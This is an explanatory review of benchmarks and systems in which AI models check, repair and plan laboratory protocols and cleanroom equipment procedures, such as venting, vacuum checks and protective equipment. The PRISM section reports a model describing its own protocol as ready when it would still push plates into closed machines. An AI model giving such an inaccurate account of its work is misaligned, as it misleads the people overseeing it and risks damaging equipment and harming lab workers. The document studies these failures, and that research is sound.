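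If the original amount has been removed and nothing in the protocol implies it, the most sensible response may be to ask the user. On the repair scale, asking would presumably score 0 because the problem remains, while a lucky guess would score 2.

Models do much better when they can choose a correction from a list. Li and colleagues also used 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols from LAB-Bench, an older biology benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% right and LabCompiler 86%, compared with 79% for people. These questions differ from those in the repair test, but the results suggest that models are better at recognizing a good correction than writing one.

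### LabCompiler's repair loop

LabCompiler repairs a protocol in a loop. It looks for suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. It then compares the new version with the original to check that the change resolves the problem, the steps and materials are consistent, and no valid content has been lost. Some of these checks are fixed rules, so they don't depend on the model's own judgment of whether the protocol is repaired.

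If the new version fails a check, LabCompiler tries again with the original, the failed version and the reasons for the failure. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, it marks the protocol as unresolved and doesn't translate it. When the available evidence can't settle an ambiguity, LabCompiler is supposed to leave the question for a person instead of inventing an answer. It also records each accepted change with the evidence for it, so a scientist can review the changes. Li and colleagues call a protocol that passes "verified", but they stress that passing doesn't prove the science is correct.

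The loop does little for missing steps. Li and colleagues compared it with a single round of diagnosis and repair on 400 of the test protocols. The loop raised the repair score by 10.4 points for steps that contradict each other and 9.1 for wrong values or reagents, but only 3.3 for vague instructions and 1.7 for deleted steps.

This is probably because the loop checks each repair against the original protocol. This works well for catching repairs that damage something else, but the original can't supply a step it doesn't contain. LabCompiler's preference for small changes may also limit it. The preference helps it avoid adding operations that the rest of the protocol doesn't support, but restoring a deleted step always requires adding one.

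### Learning from past repairs

LabCompiler builds its memory from the 400 protocols set aside for learning. It tries to repair each one, compares its attempt with the correct version, and records a general lesson, such as how to recognize and correct a certain kind of mistake. When it checks a new protocol, it retrieves relevant lessons to guide the check.

The table shows the averages over all four classes of error with different numbers of examples.

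| Examples per class | Errors named correctly | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 46.9 |
| 50 | 72.5% | 50.1 |
| 100 | 77.6% | 54.0 |

The second 50 examples helped about as much as the first 50, so a larger memory might help more. Even without memory, LabCompiler scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5, which averages 64.9% and 45.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model LabCompiler uses, gets 50.8% and 35.9 by itself.

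Memory raised the share of deletions that LabCompiler named correctly from 80.0% to 93.8%, but raised its repair score for deletions only from 39.1 to 44.4. Lessons from other protocols can describe what a missing step looks like in general, but they are less likely to contain the specific volume, reagent or waiting time that a new protocol needs.

Some of the improvement could come from learning how Li and colleagues damage protocols, because they created the errors for learning and testing in the same way. The student protocols help check this, since none of them went into the memory. Memory raised LabCompiler's naming score on these protocols from 54.4% to 76.8% and its repair score from 45.8 to 55.5, so the lessons seem to carry over to real mistakes. But these scores are averages over all four classes, so they don't show how well LabCompiler restored steps that students had left out.

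### A model trained to check each step

LabCompiler gives a general-purpose model a procedure for checking. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, instead trained a small model, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, specifically to check biology protocols. BioPRM is a process reward model, which means that it judges each step of an answer as well as the whole. It reads the user's request and the complete protocol, then estimates how likely each step is to be wrong. It also chooses the most likely of four types of error:

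- **Action:** the operation is unsuitable for the procedure.
- **Object:** the material is unsuitable for the operation.
- **Parameter:** a value or condition is wrong.
- **State:** the step needs something that earlier steps haven't established, or that is no longer available.

A missing step has no line to label, so BioPRM can mark an omission only indirectly, for example as a state error in a later step that depends on the missing one.

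Shao and colleagues tested BioPRM on 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 were wrong. They measured precision (the share of flagged steps that really are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the model flags). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table compares BioPRM with four general models that received instructions but no examples. The last column comes from a separate question about whether the protocol as a whole contains an error.

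| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct protocols judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 85.0 | 70.3 | 76.9 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 67.2 | 50.6 | 57.7 | 9.5% |
| GPT-6-luna | 41.3 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 42.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 54.4 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.7 | 55.6 | 43.5 | 50.0% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here because most steps are correct. A checker that approved every step would be 88.5% accurate, slightly more than GPT-6-luna's 88.3%. False alarms are a serious problem for some of the general models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged half of the correct protocols faulty, and a scientist would soon ignore its warnings.

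BioPRM had a considerable advantage because it was trained on more than 22,000 protocols prepared in much the same way as the test. GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 aren't OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. The results show that a small model can learn this task well, but they are weaker evidence of how well the best general models could do it.

Even BioPRM flagged and correctly labelled only 102 of 208 state errors (49%). Its F1 score was 60.0 for state errors, compared with 84.6 for actions, 71.9 for objects and 66.1 for parameters.

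The training data may partly explain this. Only about 9% of the wrong steps in the training set were state errors. In the final stage of training, BioPRM also learned from 10,586 pairs of protocols, one correct and one faulty, of which 198 involved a state error. The two protocols in a pair had to have the same number of steps and differ in a single field, so the faulty one could not be the correct one with a step deleted.

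The definition of an error is also lenient towards omissions. Shao and colleagues don't count a missing optional detail as an error in itself, or a missing prerequisite that falls outside the part of the procedure in question. They also warn the general models not to assume that an intermediate detail didn't happen because it isn't mentioned. The warning should reduce false alarms, but it could also lead the models to miss a real gap.

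The biggest limitation is that the errors were constructed by language models, which altered the protocols and proposed the labels. Two reviewers with biological expertise checked the material that Shao and colleagues had collected themselves, but not the part from SciRecipe. Constructed mistakes can be unusually obvious. In the printed example, a step that should match DNA sequences to a draft genome instead matches the draft to itself. The protocols are also short, with at most seven steps. Shao and colleagues list longer procedures and natural errors as important next steps. Because BioPRM and LabCompiler both draw on SciRecipe, their results are less independent than they look.

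### Putting steps in order and finding errors

*BioProBench* (2025) is a larger benchmark based on about 27,000 biology protocols. In one task, a model receives the steps of a protocol in random order and has to put them in the correct order. The best of ten general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the whole sequence right 51.8% of the time.

Gemini did better on pairs of steps. It scored 0.81 on Kendall's tau, which measures how well two orderings agree. The score is 1 when every pair is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed, so Gemini put about 90% of pairs in the right order. But one mistake makes a whole sequence wrong, and Gemini's performance fell sharply as the sequences got longer. Some answers also failed because the model dropped or added steps, even though it only had to rearrange the ones it was given.

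In the error-finding task, a model must classify a protocol step as correct or incorrect. Half of the steps contain a planted error, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best model was right only 65% of the time. When GPT-4 Turbo reported an error, it was right 80% of the time, but it found only 16% of the planted errors. These errors are changes to reagents, values or operations, not deleted steps, so the scores don't directly measure how well models detect omissions.

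Asking models to explain their reasoning first made some of them flag more steps as wrong without making them much more accurate. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, found 89% of the errors instead of 54%, but its overall accuracy rose only from 63% to 64% because it also rejected more correct steps. The models' explanations often didn't match the actual error, and the best model scored 0.45 out of 1 on this measure.

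The benchmark also has a writing task, in which the model produces a protocol from a request. Software counts a reference step as present if any step in the model's protocol is similar enough in meaning. By this measure, every model omitted more than half of the reference steps. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a model that combines two short steps into one could lose credit for both.

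Access to other protocols helped. An agent that searched the benchmark's own collection included 62% of the steps, compared with 43% for the best model without search, and its F1 score for finding errors was 82 instead of 59. But on 108 questions from LAB-Bench, searching the same collection raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%. Retrieval seems to help most when the collection contains something close to the protocol in question.

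These scores are old, and the leaderboard on Liu, Lv and colleagues' *BioPro Project* page lists no general model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models would probably do much better on BioProBench, because on the LAB-Bench questions about faulty protocols, GPT-4o scored 53% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 points higher.

### Carrying a change through to later steps

People often create gaps when they adapt a complete protocol. If a scientist doubles the number of samples in step 2 but doesn't update the later steps, the new version may leave out extra reagent, a larger container or another round in the centrifuge.

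In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) test whether models can follow a change through in this way. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for real experiments on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work. They turned the differences into 149 tasks based on 96 protocols. Each task has weighted criteria for a good answer, including the consequences for later steps. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task.

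In the largest group of tasks (38), the model mainly has to check a plan for anything missing, out of order or unsupported. The other tasks include interpreting results, troubleshooting and deciding what to record.

Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.1% and Kimi K3 at 45.7%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lowest of the nine models, at 34.1%. All nine could search the internet and used their highest reasoning settings. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse when a task depended on unwritten knowledge of which approach an expert would consider best.

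Claude Opus 5's score rises to 75.3% when only the best of its ten attempts at each task counts, so the model can often produce a better answer than it usually does. But a scientist would have to recognize the best attempt, and someone who could do that reliably might already know what was missing.

The scores depend somewhat on the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also one of the nine models tested. When Claude Opus 5 graded 20 of the tasks instead, every model's score rose, and Claude Opus 5's own score rose the most, by about 11 points. Claude Opus 5 came first with either judge. Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks and didn't test human experts, so the results don't show whether a scientist would do better.

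*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a related benchmark, tests newer models on designing procedures for assembling and copying pieces of DNA. GPT-6 Astra passed 27.0% of attempts at developing a protocol, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 19.0%, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 16.4%. These percentages aren't comparable with those from BenchBench-Protocol, which gives partial credit. In BenchBench-Cloning, an attempt could contain a lot of correct work and still fail because of a few decisions.

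### From biology protocols to equipment SOPs

None of these benchmarks tests SOPs for cleanroom equipment. Their protocols are almost entirely biological, and some involve no laboratory equipment. BioPRM's draft genome example, for instance, is a series of computer programs. Applying the results to a machine such as an etcher therefore requires some caution.

If the venting step were missing from APEX's reactive ion etching example, the user would reach a later step that involves opening a chamber still under vacuum. This is the same kind of omission as LabCompiler's deletions, but it is probably easier to notice than many of them because the list is short and the need to vent a vacuum chamber before opening it is basic textbook physics.

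Restoring the step completely would be harder than noticing that it is missing. A model could easily write "vent the chamber" or add a vacuum check before the etch, but it would still need the correct pressure for each on that particular machine. Tens of thousands of biology protocols are available, but these pressures may be recorded only in one laboratory's SOP or remembered by the people who use the machine. The gap between noticing a missing step and restoring it could therefore be at least as large for equipment as it is in biology.

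The final pump-down differs because it prepares the chamber for the next run, and no later step in the plan depends on it. LabCompiler's benchmark can't include this kind of omission, since its deletions always affect a later step in the same protocol. BioPRM would have no later step to flag. Many steps that protect people, such as putting on gloves, also have no later step that depends on them, so a good score on these benchmarks is little evidence that a model would notice if they were missing.

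Sometimes a model can't tell from the text whether a step is missing. APEX's etching plan has to begin with venting, but a laboratory that leaves its chamber at atmospheric pressure between runs could skip that step. A model given only the SOP would have to ask which is the case, much as the agent for EOS needed to ask whether the balance should be zeroed. LabCompiler can leave such questions for a person, but its published scores don't measure how often it does so when it should.

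## When venting, vacuum checks or protective equipment are left out

During a run on APEX's etching machine, the user vents the chamber to atmospheric pressure to load the wafer, pumps it back down to vacuum for the etch, vents it again to remove the wafer, and pumps it down before leaving. Depending on the step, leaving one out may cause a short delay, a spoiled wafer or exposure to leftover gas.

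### What each change of pressure protects

Lin and colleagues publish the steps without giving a reason for each. The reasons in this table are based on how vacuum chambers generally work, and the details vary with the machine and the gas.

| Step | What it mainly protects | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Venting before loading | The chamber and its lid | The lid won't open |
| Pumping below 100 mTorr | The result of the etch | The plasma forms in a mixture of process gas and air |
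| Venting after the etch | The operator and the etched wafer | The wafer stays locked in with leftover gas |
| Final pump-down | The machine and the next user's run | The chamber walls take up moisture from the room |

Venting only partway before loading can be worse than not venting at all, because the lid may open. If the room is at 760 Torr and the chamber is at 700 Torr, the pressure difference holds down a lid 17 cm across with about 180 newtons, the weight of roughly 18 kg. A person pulling hard can overcome that force, and air then rushes in and stirs up particles. The target pressure therefore matters as much as the instruction to vent.

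Venting can also damage the pump if the valve to it is open. Some machines have a turbomolecular pump, whose blades spin tens of thousands of times a minute and can break when air hits them suddenly. APEX's etching machine may not have a turbomolecular pump, because an ordinary mechanical pump can reach 100 mTorr by itself.

The 100 mTorr check protects the result. Pumping removes the air so that the plasma forms only in the process gas. If a speck of dirt on the seal lets air in, the pump may sound normal while the pressure levels off at, say, 500 mTorr. An operator who reads the gauge would stop there, but one following the instruction "run the pump for three minutes" would carry on. Air contains oxygen, and oxygen plasma removes photoresist, so the leak could thin the resist that shields parts of the wafer, even though the run would still finish on time and at the right power.

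After the etch, the chamber contains leftover process gas and byproducts from the plasma reacting with the wafer and the resist. Some of these can be toxic or corrosive, depending on the process, so operators generally pump them out or flush the chamber with nitrogen before opening it. The instruction "vent the chamber" doesn't cover this step unless the machine does it automatically. The etched wafer is also in the chamber this time, and a fast vent can stir up particles that land on it.

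The final pump-down keeps moisture and dust out of the chamber between runs. Water sticks to metal walls and comes off slowly under vacuum, so a chamber left open to the room takes longer to pump down next time. Leaving out the pump-down doesn't interfere with the next user's plan, because that plan starts with venting and the chamber is already at atmospheric pressure.

In Lin and colleagues' step-tracking tests, general models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano often chose the wrong step for an image and failed to recognize this final pump-down. One likely reason is that a closed chamber looks much the same in both pump-downs, so a single image doesn't show whether the etch has already happened. Repeated steps could also hide an omission in a written plan. A plan missing one of its two vents still contains the words "vent the chamber", so searching for that phrase wouldn't reveal the missing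 step.

How much a missing step matters also depends on the machine. Many machines have interlocks, which are switches or software that block unsafe actions, such as applying power while the pressure is too high. A missing pressure check may delay the user by only a few minutes if the machine has an interlock, but it may ruin the wafer if there isn't one. A short SOP rarely describes the machine's interlocks, so a model can't infer from it which steps have a backup.

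### Gaps in APEX's two examples

The published examples for RIE and spin-coating both list gloves and goggles as equipment, but neither has a step for putting them on. The RIE example includes a vacuum check with a numerical value, but none of the six steps in the spin-coating example is a check that the vacuum is holding the wafer on the chuck.

The edge of a 100 mm wafer spinning at 3,000 revolutions per minute moves at about 16 metres per second, or 57 km/h. The wafer can fly off and break if the suction fails, and weak suction may let it shift and be coated unevenly.

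In APEX's vacuum-fault demonstration, the spin coater itself reported the fault, so a written check is partly redundant on a machine with a working sensor. Without one, the user would have to know to check that the wafer was held securely before starting. GPT-4o's code for the Argonne robot sometimes left out the vacuum that holds the substrate.

In etching, gloves mainly keep skin oils and particles off the wafer and out of the chamber. In spin-coating, they also keep photoresist and its solvents off the user's hands, and goggles protect the eyes from splashes. In both procedures, the user should put on gloves before touching the wafer. In spin-coating, goggles should be on before anyone opens the photoresist.

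One argument for leaving protective clothing out of a plan is that cleanroom users already put on a suit, a hood and gloves at the entrance, so repeating this in every plan would only make the plans longer. Harvard also handles personal protective equipment (PPE) above the level of individual procedures. According to the Harvard EHS safety office's page *Assessment and Inspection Management System*, lead researchers or people they appoint must follow a PPE policy for laboratories and use a central system to manage PPE assessments.

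This is a good reply for the suit and the first pair of gloves. It is weaker for goggles and chemical-resistant gloves, because entrance clothing is mainly meant to keep people from contaminating the wafers and may not protect the wearer from a particular solvent. An equipment list also has no place for rules about when to take PPE off. Harvard EHS, for example, tells researchers to avoid wearing gloves outside their laboratory and never to touch shared surfaces there with gloved hands.

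APEX's lists supply names for things the headset camera might see, and gloves are nearly always in view. The experts may have listed gloves and goggles for that purpose rather than for safety. If so, the lack of a step for putting them on may not be an oversight.

These gaps can't show how often APEX omits a protective step, because there are only two examples and experts wrote them, not the planning agent. But both examples in the agent's prompt list PPE as equipment and never as an action. Since examples are good at teaching format, the agent could plausibly follow that pattern when it plans a new procedure, including one outside a cleanroom. Lin and colleagues don't report testing this. None of their four kinds of user error, chosen because they can irreversibly affect the experiment, involves protective equipment.

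### Recognizing hazards

A planning agent can copy a venting step from a good SOP without identifying the hazard the step addresses. When it adapts an SOP or writes a new one, it has to identify the hazards itself.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions in line with OSHA's rules, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions. Some of the open-ended questions require the model to identify the hazards in a scenario, and others require it to predict what an unsafe action would lead to.

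No model scored above 70% on identifying hazards. The average was 52.9% on improper operation, the category that would probably include opening a chamber too early. The models were also weak on using equipment, and they underestimated the need for protective gear. Proprietary models tended to do better than models that anyone can download on the multiple-choice questions, but the two groups did about equally well on the open-ended ones.

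The models in this test had a scenario and no SOP, while a planning agent usually has an SOP that already contains most of the precautions. A score of 70% for hazards therefore doesn't mean that a plan would be missing 30% of its safety steps. The scores are more relevant when the SOP leaves out a precaution. The model then has to identify the hazard before it can write a step to deal with it, and even if it does, it may mention the hazard in a note and leave the steps unchanged.

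Zhou and colleagues also tried two common ways to improve the answers. Adding examples to the prompt had little effect and sometimes lowered the scores, while retrieving reference material often lowered them.

The result for examples is consistent with the chemistry tests, where models mainly learned format from the examples. A few solved safety questions are unlikely to include the hazard in the next question.

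The retrieval result is more surprising, because a safety manual should contain the answers. A retrieved passage may be about a similar chemical with different hazards, or cover one hazard so thoroughly that the model neglects the others. Retrieval worked better for biology protocols in BioProBench, where the agent searched a collection of closely related procedures. A standard operating procedure for the same machine might therefore help more than a general manual, though Zhou and colleagues' results don't show whether it would.

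The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform. Later results come from a harder setting, in which models must find hazards in camera images and then plan what to do.

### Planning around hazards in a real laboratory

For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. They used these scenes to build 164 tasks, ranging from grasping an object to long experiments that involve moving around the room. Experts wrote the first tasks to fit OSHA's laboratory standard, and GPT-5.2 generated more under the same rules.

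Each task has one of four risk levels. The robot may carry out a harmless task by itself. It should double-check a low-risk one, stop and alert a person if the risk is moderate, and refuse if the risk is high.

The benchmark has two tests. The first has 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the second, a model names the unsafe factors it can see, identifies the kinds of accident they could cause, and writes a sequence of actions. Human annotators had already done the same for every task. The safety score is the average of the measures from the second test.

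Across the models in the main results, the average safety score was 32 points lower than the average multiple-choice score. For people with relevant training, the gap was less than 5 points. The table shows five of the models. "Feasible plan" is GPT-4o's rating of whether the plan would work within the safety rules, and "matches experts" is the percentage of plans that agreed with the human annotators' plan. The last column is the percentage of moderate- and high-risk tasks whose risk the model underestimated.

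| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Feasible plan | Matches experts | Risk underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 86.6 | 50.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 42.1 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 82.3 | 41.5 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 78.4 | 32.9 | 28.6 |

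Multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how safely models planned. The o3 model had the highest multiple-choice score in the main results, yet it underestimated the risk in nearly half of the dangerous tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores, but their safety scores differed by almost 10 points. A list of possible answers may help a model identify a hazard it would otherwise miss. Similarly, models in the LabCompiler study were much better at choosing a correction to a protocol than writing one.

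The two columns about plans are the most relevant to missing steps. GPT-4o rated GPT-5.2's plans almost as highly as the human ones, but only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched what the experts would do. Sun, Chi and colleagues conclude that the rating is too generous and doesn't penalize subtle safety violations. That seems likely, since a plan can look workable without a precaution. But there is often more than one safe way to do a task, so some of the plans that didn't match were probably fine, and Sun, Chi and colleagues treat matching mainly as a reference measure. The people in the study, who had the advantage of training in the field, wrote plans that matched 85% of the time, so different but equally good plans are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

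The 32-point drop isn't a simple measure of how much less the models know when they have to plan, because the safety score averages several metrics, and some are much harsher than a multiple-choice mark. For example, one divides the number of unsafe factors that the model and the annotators both named by the number that either named. If the annotators list two factors and the model lists those two plus two others, it scores 50%, even though it missed none of the annotators' factors. The human score shows that high marks are still possible.

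Sun, Chi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet with different prompts. Adding worked examples raised multiple-choice accuracy only slightly, while removing the explicit safety rules made safety performance substantially worse. So general rules in the prompt did more for safety than examples, at least for these two models. APEX's prompt relies more on examples for safety, including for the use of gloves and goggles.

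LABSHIELD has some weaknesses as evidence about the best models. GPT-5.2 helped generate the tasks it was then tested on, which could have given it a small advantage, and it leads Gemini 3 Pro by only about one point. The newest models tested are from late 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

The benchmark also differs from cleanroom work. Its workbench, fume hood and sink don't involve vacuum chambers, and the robot doesn't need gloves or goggles. The robot's plans can fail in other ways, such as continuing when it should stop and warn someone. The scores are therefore evidence of whether models notice danger and act on it, but only indirect evidence of whether they would include a vent or a vacuum check.

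### When AI writes the safety instructions

Some people already ask chatbots for safety advice directly. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Act as Virtual Safety Officers?* (Subasinghe et al., 2025, *ACS Chemical Health & Safety*) tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in this role. According to Maurer's *Student Question of the Week*, a blog post for trainee teachers, the chatbots often answered questions about PPE with generic advice such as "wear gloves", which isn't enough for many chemicals. Nitrile gloves, for example, let the solvent dichloromethane through. The post is a second-hand account and gives no error rate, but the problem it describes also arises when an equipment list includes "gloves" without specifying the type.

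Maurer also ran a small experiment with a school procedure for growing copper sulfate crystals. The original has students warm water on a hot plate and put on heat-resistant gloves to add the crystals, but it doesn't mention goggles. Maurer asked ChatGPT 5.1 to simplify it for beginners. The new version kept the volumes and temperatures, and made putting on the gloves a separate step just before adding the crystals. It also added an instruction to keep safety goggles on at all times.

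That is better than either APEX example, because the PPE appears among the steps. But the list first mentions goggles after the students have heated the water, so a student following it literally would heat the water without them. A simple check for the word "goggles" would miss this error.

Maurer's result shows that a model can add protective steps that its source lacks, though one answer about one procedure can't show how reliable ChatGPT is, and Maurer doesn't claim that it does. If the goal were a faithful copy, both the goggles and the new instruction to turn off the hot plate before adding the crystals would count as inventions. The goggles are probably an improvement, but turning off the hot plate changes the experiment, because the water starts to cool while the students are still dissolving crystals, and cooler water dissolves less.

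Laboratories can also have AI write the whole standard operating procedure. *AI-Powered Standard Operating Procedure Generation and Optimization Using Large Language Models* (Mallouhy, Alqahtani and Lardhi, 2026) describes a system that does this for chemistry laboratories. It retrieves information from equipment manuals and scientific papers, and users choose which sections to include, such as safety guidelines, calibration and the procedure itself. Mallouhy and colleagues say the system saves a great deal of time while keeping accuracy and safety high.

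Retrieving from the manual should help with machine-specific details such as pressures. But if "wear goggles" appears only in the safety guidelines section, someone working from the procedure section at the bench may never see it. Repeating each warning at the relevant step, as the EPA advises, would prevent this.

People who review AI-written procedures may not notice what is missing. *Proceed with Caution*, an August 2026 presentation by Michigan Tech's safety staff, warns that the most dangerous drafts are mostly correct and confidently written but lack the precise controls that keep people safe. It adds that busy reviewers tend to correct the style of such drafts instead of checking each physical step. The presentation includes no data on this, but the AutoLabs tests give the warning some support, since the engineer who reviewed those procedures overlooked missing stirring commands.

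No known study counts how often AI-written plans omit venting or vacuum checks, or scores AI-written SOPs on protective equipment. The closest studies test related skills, such as recognizing hazards, restoring deleted steps in biology protocols or answering questions about protective equipment. A model could do well on all of these tests and still leave out a final pump-down, and a model that does badly on them could avoid omissions by copying every step correctly from a good SOP.

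*LabGuard* (2026) tests whether a model can translate written laboratory safety rules, including some on equipment checks and PPE, into formal conditions that software can monitor during an experiment. Its benchmark starts with 203 rules, of which 71 come from safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in a public chemical database, 50 from experts and 20 from chemical safety references. Rewording these rules expands the set to 812 examples. If a laboratory has never written down "check the chuck vacuum before spinning", the model would have no such rule to translate.

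## Checking a plan before and during execution

LabCompiler's repair loop and BioPRM check for gaps by reading the protocol. Other systems run the plan in a simulated laboratory, compare it with the equipment's limits, test each action just before a robot performs it, or monitor a person carrying it out. Whether a system can find a missing step depends mostly on what it compares the plan with.

### Critique and simulation in PRISM

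*PRISM* describes a system that writes and checks protocols for a group of robots at Argonne National Laboratory. An arm carries plates of samples between machines that dispense liquids, heat and cool the samples, seal the plates, peel off the seals and measure the results. Language models first criticize the plan while it is still in plain English. A model then translates it into robot commands, and software runs them in a simulation.

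Four agents share the planning. The first searches the web for a procedure, and the second turns it into structured steps. The third looks for missing information, inconsistent volumes and logical gaps, and the fourth makes corrections and sends the plan back to the third. All four use the same model with different instructions, so the third may well have the same blind spots as the second. In the simpler version of the system, a single agent does everything.

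PRISM's developers compared the two versions on PCR, a routine method for copying DNA, using five models. Some prompts specified the volumes, the layout of the plate and the format of each step. Others gave only the goal and the main constraints of the equipment. Protocols from the detailed prompts had to meet six criteria:

- the right source and destination for each liquid
- the right volumes
- exactly three heating and cooling steps
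- the required format
- the right reagents for test and control samples
- a suitable pipette

The open-ended prompts had eight similar criteria, including enough space between test and control samples and no overfilled wells. The table shows how many criteria each protocol met, as scored in the *PRISM* preprint.

| Model | Detailed prompt, four agents | Detailed prompt, one agent | Goal only, four agents | Goal only, one agent |
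|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

One agent did at least as well as four for every model when the prompts were detailed. With only a goal, the extra agents helped GPT-5 and the Claude models but made both Gemini models worse. These scores only partly support the developers' conclusion that several agents are generally more accurate. GPT-5's perfect score in the first column is partly automatic, because the protocol it wrote became the reference for the others after a biologist approved it.

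Each model had up to three rounds of correction. GPT-5 reached a correct protocol in all four settings and Claude Opus 4.1 in one, while the other models never did. Some later rounds made the protocol worse by adding redundant steps or changing correct actions. Some scores in the table must describe protocols before correction, because GPT-5 working alone from the goal met only half the criteria but had a correct protocol after two rounds.

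The case for using several agents is stronger for long procedures. The developers also tried Cell Painting, which involves staining cells with several dyes and washing them repeatedly. Single agents often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while the four-agent version kept the steps in order. This comparison is based on a biologist's review rather than scores.

### What the simulation catches

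The second stage starts with a basic software check that every command names a real robot, an action that robot can perform, and the right inputs. The simulation then moves 3D models of the robots through the protocol. It detects unexpected collisions, plates that aren't where they should be, and positions the arm can't reach. When a run fails, the language model receives a description of the problem in English and writes a new version of the protocol.

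Six models, the original five plus the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, translated the same PCR plan into robot commands. All except GPT-5 omitted the commands to open the thermocycler (which heats and cools the samples) and the plate reader before inserting the plate. The prompt described the robots' special requirements, so the models probably had the information they needed. They seem to have followed the pattern of the other robots, most of which don't have to be opened first.

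Opening a machine is a critical step because otherwise the arm would push the plate into a closed lid. Claude Opus 4.1's first protocol scored 0.94 out of 1 for matching the correct sequence, but it could still have damaged the equipment. The simulation found these omissions because each missing step left a physical obstacle in the way.

GPT-5 passed the simulation on its first run. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two runs, because after one error message they also corrected the same mistake elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the lid named in the message, so they needed a third run to fix the other.

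Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed on its third run, but its protocol omitted the step of peeling the seal off the plate before measuring the samples. The simulation could not detect this because it covers shapes and movements but not liquids, chemistry or biology, and a sealed plate fits into the reader as well as an unsealed one. A researcher noticed the omission and told the model, which then added the step.

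The developers also tested whether a model could replace the simulation by checking its own work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan for two plates that would have put both in the plate reader at once. When asked to review its commands, the model found the conflict and moved the first plate elsewhere. That blocked a transfer point, which the model found and fixed in the next review. It then described the protocol as ready, even though the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines and held some at the wrong angle. The test covered only one model and one plan, but the model was evidently better at finding conflicts between written steps than at finding missing steps.

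Finally, the developers ran a PCR protocol on the real robots. The test samples showed copied DNA, the controls did not, and the readings were similar to those from a manual run.

### Fixed equipment rules in BioProAgent

*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of rules instead of a simulation, which would involve measuring the laboratory and modelling each machine. Its registry covers 22 instruments and gives the permitted settings for each action, such as a maximum speed for a centrifuge. It also has rules about the state of the equipment. For example, a machine may not shake an unsealed plate, and a container must hold more liquid than the pipette will draw from it.

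A language model drafts the protocol, and a model given a second prompt reviews the draft for problems such as missing controls or poor biosafety. The approved draft becomes machine code, which ordinary software checks against the registry. A fixed controller decides which stage comes next, so the model can't skip a check. If the code breaks a serious rule, the controller sends it back for repair and blocks it from running until it passes.

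In one example, the model's plan set a centrifuge to run at 25,000 times the force of gravity. The rule checker rejected this, and the model lowered the setting to the limit of 15,000. In another, the plan sealed a plate before transferring liquid to it, and the correction put the transfer first.

Both corrections satisfy the equipment rules, but the first might spoil the experiment. Particles settle more slowly at the lower force, so the sample may need a longer spin, and a speed limit includes no instruction to extend it.

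Liu and colleagues compared BioProAgent with a direct prompt and with three general agent designs, all using Gemini 3 Flash. The three general agents had the same tools as BioProAgent, including the rule checker, but could choose whether to use the checker. The table shows results from 41 short synthetic biology tasks. Compliance measures how well the code follows the equipment rules, and accuracy measures whether it has the right operations and settings.

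| Method | Compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 99.6% | 28.7% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Reflexion | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

BioProAgent's main advantage is accuracy. The paper emphasizes the gap in compliance between BioProAgent and ReAct, but a direct prompt complied better than either. Liu and colleagues explain that direct prompts tend to produce simple, conservative code. The formula for compliance rewards this:

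$$\text{compliance} = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2\,n_{\text{serious}} - 0.05\,n_{\text{warnings}})$$

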